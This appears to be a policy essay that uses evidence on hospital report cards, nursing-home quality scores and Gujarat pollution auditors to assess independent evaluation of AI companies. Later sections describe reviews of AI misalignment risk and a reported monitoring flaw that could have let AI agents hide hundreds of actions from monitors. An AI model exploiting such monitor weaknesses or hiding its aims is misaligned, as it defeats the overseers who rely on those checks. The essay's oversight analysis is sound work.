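The table shows the estimated effects of the report cards on heart attack patients, in percentage points. Where it gives a range, the two figures come from different assumptions about when New York's report cards began to have an effect.

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients (not in hospital the year before) | Sicker patients (in hospital the year before) |
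|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 | About 0 |
| Angioplasty (opening the artery with a balloon) | −1.0 to −1.7, not significant | −1.5 to −1.7 |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Death | +0.1 to +0.4, not significant | +0.4 to +0.8, significant only at the upper figure |

Outcomes improved slightly for healthier patients but worsened much more for sicker ones. But when Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, as the earlier studies had, deaths within a year had fallen by about one percentage point. Anyone judging by the published death rates would have thought that care for heart disease was improving.

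Lost operations alone cannot explain all the harm to sicker patients. For every 100 of them, fewer than two missed an angioplasty, while about two more returned to hospital with heart failure. Even if every missing angioplasty would have prevented a return, some of the increase would remain. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious in general. Patients did wait longer for treatment, and the share who had an angioplasty on the first day fell by about two percentage points.

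One probable benefit of report cards was that teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating difficult cases, took on a larger share of the sicker heart attack patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that patients were choosing hospitals at the same time as surgeons were selecting them, which makes the evidence on bypass patients harder to interpret too. But patients' choice of hospital can't explain why bypass patients became healthier across the two states as a whole.

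The study covers only two states with these report cards and at most four years of their use. Over a longer period, poor surgeons might have improved or given up the operation. The way the states counted deaths may also have mattered. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no clear sign of selection there. A hospital that declines to operate on a heart attack patient can't easily keep that patient out of its heart attack figures. But those two states relied on cruder billing data, and similar federal figures were already public, so readers may have paid less attention to the state figures.

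### Signs of better care

Other studies found that public scores did improve care. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* summarises several done after the federal government began publishing nursing home scores online in 2002. Homes used fewer physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs, and fewer residents were in pain, largely because the homes changed how they worked. In a 2004 survey, 80% of the administrators who replied had looked at their first report card, but what they did next depended on whether they thought the scores were valid. In AI, the equivalent would be a company that adopts a safer method after publishing a poor result.

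The evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* cites a randomised trial in which publishing quality scores did not significantly improve the care of patients with heart attacks or heart failure. Researchers chose at random which hospitals had their scores published, so other changes at the time can't easily explain the result. A later post on Healthcare Economist lists a 2023 German study that found no overall improvement and a 2012 study of Medicare's hospital scores that found little or no effect on deaths from three conditions.

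According to a 2012 post on Healthcare Economist, report cards improve quality only if the public can see them. If so, outside pressure would do more to improve hospitals than seeing their own scores in private. But in one of the two studies the post relies on, Dranove and colleagues did not test private report cards, and they found that sicker patients did worse under public ones.

Improvements can also be temporary. State inspectors visit American nursing homes about once a year, unannounced but on a fairly predictable schedule. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that homes respond strongly to an inspection and then drop nearly all of the changes as soon as it ends. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that residents' survival follows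 the same pattern. The inspection ratings still help people choose between homes because they predict which ones are better, but they probably make usual care look better than it is.

### What nursing homes neglected

The federal Nursing Home Quality Initiative began in six states in April 2002 and reached the rest that November. It published measures of residents' health, such as how many had pressure sores, needed more help with daily activities or spent most of their time in bed. It gave much less attention to residents' quality of life and how well homes were run.

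Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on published quality measures and got worse on unpublished ones. The homes did not cut spending on staff and other things that affect quality, so they seem to have shifted effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts.

Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* gives more detail on the first months of the policy. It uses inspections of 5,434 homes in 2002 to compare changes in the six pilot states with changes in states that had not yet joined. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and record a fault wherever one falls below the minimum standard, so the inspections cover many things that the new scores left out.

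Lu examined five published measures, and two of them improved. The share of residents who spent most of their time in bed or a chair fell by about one percentage point, and so did the share who had lost control of their bladder or bowels. But inspectors found about 1.2 more faults per visit than they would have without the policy, compared with an average of 6.7. Most of the extra faults concerned quality of life or administration. Unpublished aspects of medical and nursing care hardly changed. Lu suggests that homes' work on the published measures also helped some of this care, and that this made up for the attention they moved away from it.

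The estimate of 1.2 is uncertain, partly because most of it depends on statistical adjustments. Faults in for-profit homes rose from 6.84 to 6.98 per visit in the pilot states and fell from 7.23 to 6.96 in the others, a difference of only about 0.4. With only six pilot states, a change in how strictly a few of them inspected homes could also have affected the result.

A rise in faults doesn't prove that residents were worse off, either. Lu uses "teaching to the test" as a neutral term, because the published measures may be the ones that matter most to residents' health. The categories that got worse include lighting and the choice of food, which a resident might gladly give up for help with walking, but also infection control.

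Profit doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Non-profit homes started with fewer faults than others but responded similarly to the policy. Among the non-profits, faults increased more in homes that relied more on donations, perhaps because these homes were especially keen to impress donors with good scores. An AI company's charitable mission may therefore do little to prevent substitution.

The later national evidence is more mixed. On unpublished measures, homes with low published scores improved less than high-scoring homes or got worse. High-scoring homes also cut their nurses' hours less when homes across the country were cutting them. These results are consistent with Lu's view that better published scores don't guarantee better care in other areas, but they suggest that well-run homes can improve both. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality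 of Postacute Care*, also describe the evidence for public reporting as mixed and its effect on quality in general as uncertain.

### Falls that homes did not report

Since 2008, the government has also given each nursing home a rating of one to five stars. *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023) cites research showing that one-star homes lost customers and five-star homes gained them. According to slides from the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2026), the ratings use data from inspections, staffing figures, billing records and assessments that the homes fill in themselves.

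The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) checks these assessments against hospital bills for falls that put residents enrolled in Medicare in hospital. The Washington Times (2025) describes a five-star home that had reported only three of its falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

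Home health agencies did even worse. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that they did not report 55% of serious falls, and that the agencies with the lowest published fall rates reported falls least often. Families who use the scores to find a safe agency may therefore be choosing one that keeps poor records. The pattern doesn't prove cheating, since an agency that forgets to report falls will also have a low rate.

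Researchers disagree about how much of the missing information is deliberate. *Under pressure* (2019) describes false reporting by nursing homes as a strong possibility. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023), Sanghavi and Chen studied 13,179 homes and found that underreporting of falls and pressure ulcers was widespread and had little connection with most characteristics of a home. Homes with more White residents were better at reporting falls, while homes with more Black residents were better at reporting ulcers. Dishonesty by a few owners would not explain this pattern well.

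An AI company could similarly describe its testing more favourably without changing how it tests.

### Adding a second source

The government has begun to fix one of the self-reported scores, the share of long-term residents who receive antipsychotic drugs. These drugs can kill elderly people with dementia, and homes sometimes use them to keep residents quiet. The inspector general warned in 2021 that homes' own assessments might be inaccurate, so the Medicare agency, CMS (2025), decided to add insurance claims to the data. Provider's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure* reports that the agency planned the change for October 2025 but delayed it until January 2026.

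Claims data should reveal many prescriptions that a home fails to report, but a home can still lower its score by changing residents' diagnoses. The score excludes residents with schizophrenia, which gives homes an incentive to record that diagnosis, according to HHS OIG. If 20 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, its score is 20%. If the home then diagnoses schizophrenia in ten of the 20, its score falls to 11% (10 of 90), although everyone still takes the same drugs. The reform kept this exclusion. In April 2026, the agency corrected the new calculation because it had failed to exclude some residents with the diagnosis, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide*.

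These problems also make the earlier fall in antipsychotic use harder to interpret. Some homes probably prescribed less, but in studies that relied on the homes' own records, unrecorded prescriptions or new diagnoses could have looked like better care.

For falls, the inspector general recommended adding data from other sources too, but expected this to take years. Until then, it wanted the agency to train staff better and use data analysis to find homes that underreport them. The agency agreed.

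### From scores to descriptions of methods

The evidence in this case is about disclosing outcomes, and some of it doesn't apply well to disclosing practices. Surgeons could improve their death rates by choosing which patients to treat, because a death rate is an average over patients. An AI company's score on a safety test has the same weakness, because it is an average over questions or tasks. But choosing easy cases wouldn't help a company that says an expert reviews every change to a training system, because that statement covers every change and not an average. The company would have to narrow what the statement covers, for example by counting fewer things as changes.

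Lu's finding could apply to AI companies that have to follow the practices they publish, because experts who spend more time on promised reviews have less time for other safety work. But publishing a practice can also improve work that the document doesn't mention. Fracking companies, for example, seem to have handled their wastewater better after publishing their fluid recipes.

Inaccurate reporting is probably a greater danger with practices than with scores. The inspector general could count the unreported falls because hospitals had billed Medicare for treating them, but there is usually no such outside record of how an AI company tested its model.

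## Independent checks: pollution auditors in Gujarat and AI evaluators

Governments and some AI companies now want independent evaluators to inspect AI companies and record how they work. Inspection might change how the companies work, or only make their documents more accurate. The AI arrangements are too new to show which, but a randomised experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat measured both effects.

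### Readings just below the limit

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the board. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to hire private auditors in two industrial regions.

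Under the ordinary rules, the board certified auditors, limited how many years one firm could audit the same plant, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors known for leniency got more work. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

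To find out how false the reports were, the researchers had engineers from independent colleges measure the same pollutants in the same places. The table shows the results for airborne particles. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Airborne particles | Auditors' readings | Engineers' re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Ordinary system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
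| Reformed system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the re-checks did not. Both would have bunched there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit to suit them. Auditors were apparently inventing numbers that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they reported nearly 85% of readings as legal, but only 56% were legal in the re-checks, so about 29% of the readings were falsely reported as legal.

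### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a reformed system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a common fund. The engineers re-checked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

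The researchers measured accuracy by subtracting the re-check from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of the re-checks for that pollutant. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then gave the two averages equal weight. An auditor who matched every re-check would score 0. Under the ordinary system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the re-checks.

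The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting better people. But the readings still bunched somewhat below the limit.

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other plants. If pollution followed a bell curve, this would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants improved most, which fits the board's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The threat was credible because the board had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

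The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and if auditors weren't randomly assigned to plants, they might still profit from being lenient. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, since the new fee was about $420 higher than the old price, but taking proper measurements added an estimated $520 to an auditor's costs. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect, but it comes from comparing years, not from the random assignment of plants to the reform.

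A fall in pollution also doesn't show which practices changed, because a plant could have installed new equipment, run its existing filters more often or burned less fuel. But the plants did more than correct their paperwork, even though they had no new duty to publish. The auditors' reports went to the plant and the board, so plants were probably responding to officials who had better information and could punish them.

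### California's registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws on checking AI systems. SB 813 provides for Independent Verification Organizations, which assess AI systems and models and must meet requirements that include suitable expertise. According to the California State Senate, the scheme is voluntary, falls under the state's Government Operations Agency and takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

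According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the verification bill, ordinary auditors would register with the state, and the best qualified could become verification organisations. These would be "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system went beyond the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported that version of the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

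Gujarat's auditors were certified, had to meet technical standards and risked losing their certificates, but they filed false reports anyway because plants could choose among them. A registry of AI auditors can likewise exclude unqualified auditors and remove dishonest ones, but if companies can pick any registered auditor, those known to be demanding may get little work. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can also decide not to have its model assessed.

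### Anthropic's evaluators

Companies have moved faster than the state. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun work. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions.

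Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

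METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic itself says pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude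 Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, reformed system | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A common fund | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Who re-checks the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | No announced arrangement | No announced arrangement |

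Accenture's position is close to that of an ordinary auditor in Gujarat. METR's is better because METR takes no payment for its evaluations. However, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR receives free use of AI models, which it also uses for its own research. A strict evaluator could therefore lose valuable access even if it charges nothing. Neither arrangement has anything like the random re-checks, so a careless evaluation could go unnoticed.

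### Agreement for a different reason

METR's reviewers didn't have this level of access for their October review of the August risk report, because their engagement began before Anthropic announced it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

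In the section they reviewed, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives eight claims in support, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model did misbehave.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July 2026 was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

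The most important part of the review is METR's reason for agreeing. If the models are safe because they are weak, the argument for their safety will stop holding as they improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve them. An argument based on good training or reliable monitoring might also have applied to the next model.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Omitting examples can give readers too favourable an impression even if every published sentence is true. But embarrassing examples can also be dangerous to publish, because a description of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it, so the omission does not prove that Anthropic was trying to look better.

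Even so, the check was limited, because the reviewers could compare what Anthropic told them with what it told the public, but not with its logs. The equivalent in Gujarat would be reading a plant's private notebook without measuring its smoke.

METR had much more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The section covers the danger of models speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a related study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR interviewed staff and received internal data over about eleven weeks. This access let METR check a claim about a threshold against the company's own data, which the October reviewers could not do. Anthropic's redactions kept METR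 from publishing its more detailed estimates.

### Better arguments and repaired monitors

METR's reviews have clearly changed Anthropic's documents. During the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed it again. A better report is weak evidence of better research, because a company can respond to such criticism either by investigating further or by explaining what it already knew.

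OpenAI is a clearer case of a company changing its practice. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, although the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received.

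An engineer can fix a known gap in a monitor, but a company whose evidence can't rule out misalignment may have no quick response except to rewrite the report. Outside checks are therefore likely to improve security and monitoring before they improve how companies test a model's aims.

Neither company faced a penalty like those in Gujarat. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix a broken monitor, just as a factory has its own reasons to stop losing solvent. If a finding would delay a profitable model, an evaluator who can only publish it may have much less influence than Gujarat's pollution board, which could have a plant's electricity cut off.

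### Whether a small non-profit can check a large company

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and is too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges also argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that a bank supervisor, unlike METR, has the government's power to act.

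METR's record is a partial reply, because METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, some of them while Anthropic still had a veto. In Gujarat, the same auditors became more honest when plants no longer chose and paid them, which also suggests that incentives matter a great deal. But a common fund wouldn't remove friendships, and an evaluator who reports every fact honestly may still trust a friend's judgement too much.

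The Gujarat system would be hard to copy because very few organisations can currently assess a leading AI model. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because 42 audit firms were available in the first year. Training more people would help, and Ziosi and co-authors say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluation. Accenture's planned investment should also add capacity, but if AI companies pay for most of it, the new evaluators will have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit.

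Commercial secrecy could shrink the pool of evaluators further. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. This would protect secrets, but each company would need its own specialists, and nobody could directly compare the companies' methods.

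Secrecy also affects what evaluators can publish. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had the right to publish without a veto. The quick change is welcome, but Anthropic could also worsen the terms later.

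On 14 October, METR proposed terms for all developers, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access. Such terms would let readers see when an evaluator had been unable to answer a question, but the question would remain unanswered. METR's team at Anthropic can't see model architecture, for example, so a team with the same access at OpenAI couldn't settle whether Astra's design made it harder to monitor. Giving the full findings to a regulator would solve more of the problem, as in Gujarat, where officials could act on readings without publishing them.

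### What an evaluator's checklist could fix in place

Even well-paid, independent evaluators could make methods worse if they all worked from the same checklist. A company would have little reason to develop a better test if its auditor gave credit only for the standard one. One remedy is California's idea of verifiers who look beyond minimum compliance. Another is to let evaluators investigate freely inside the company, as METR and Redwood did when they attacked OpenAI's monitors.

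Giving evaluators freedom to investigate makes their own work harder to check. The engineers in Gujarat could catch a false reading because they and the auditors agreed on how to measure particles in smoke. But two capable evaluators may examine the same AI model and honestly disagree about whether it hides its aims, so paying them by how closely they agree would mostly reward them for copying each other.

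But much of an AI evaluation consists of facts that a second person could check, such as how many tests the company ran, whether anyone read the monitors' alerts, and in what share of training a grader could see the model's reasoning. Suppose an evaluator confirms ten such statements that are false, and a second team has a one-in-five chance of re-checking each one, as in Gujarat. The second team would have an 89% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who knew this would have a strong reason to look at the logs before signing, and could still use new methods for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer.
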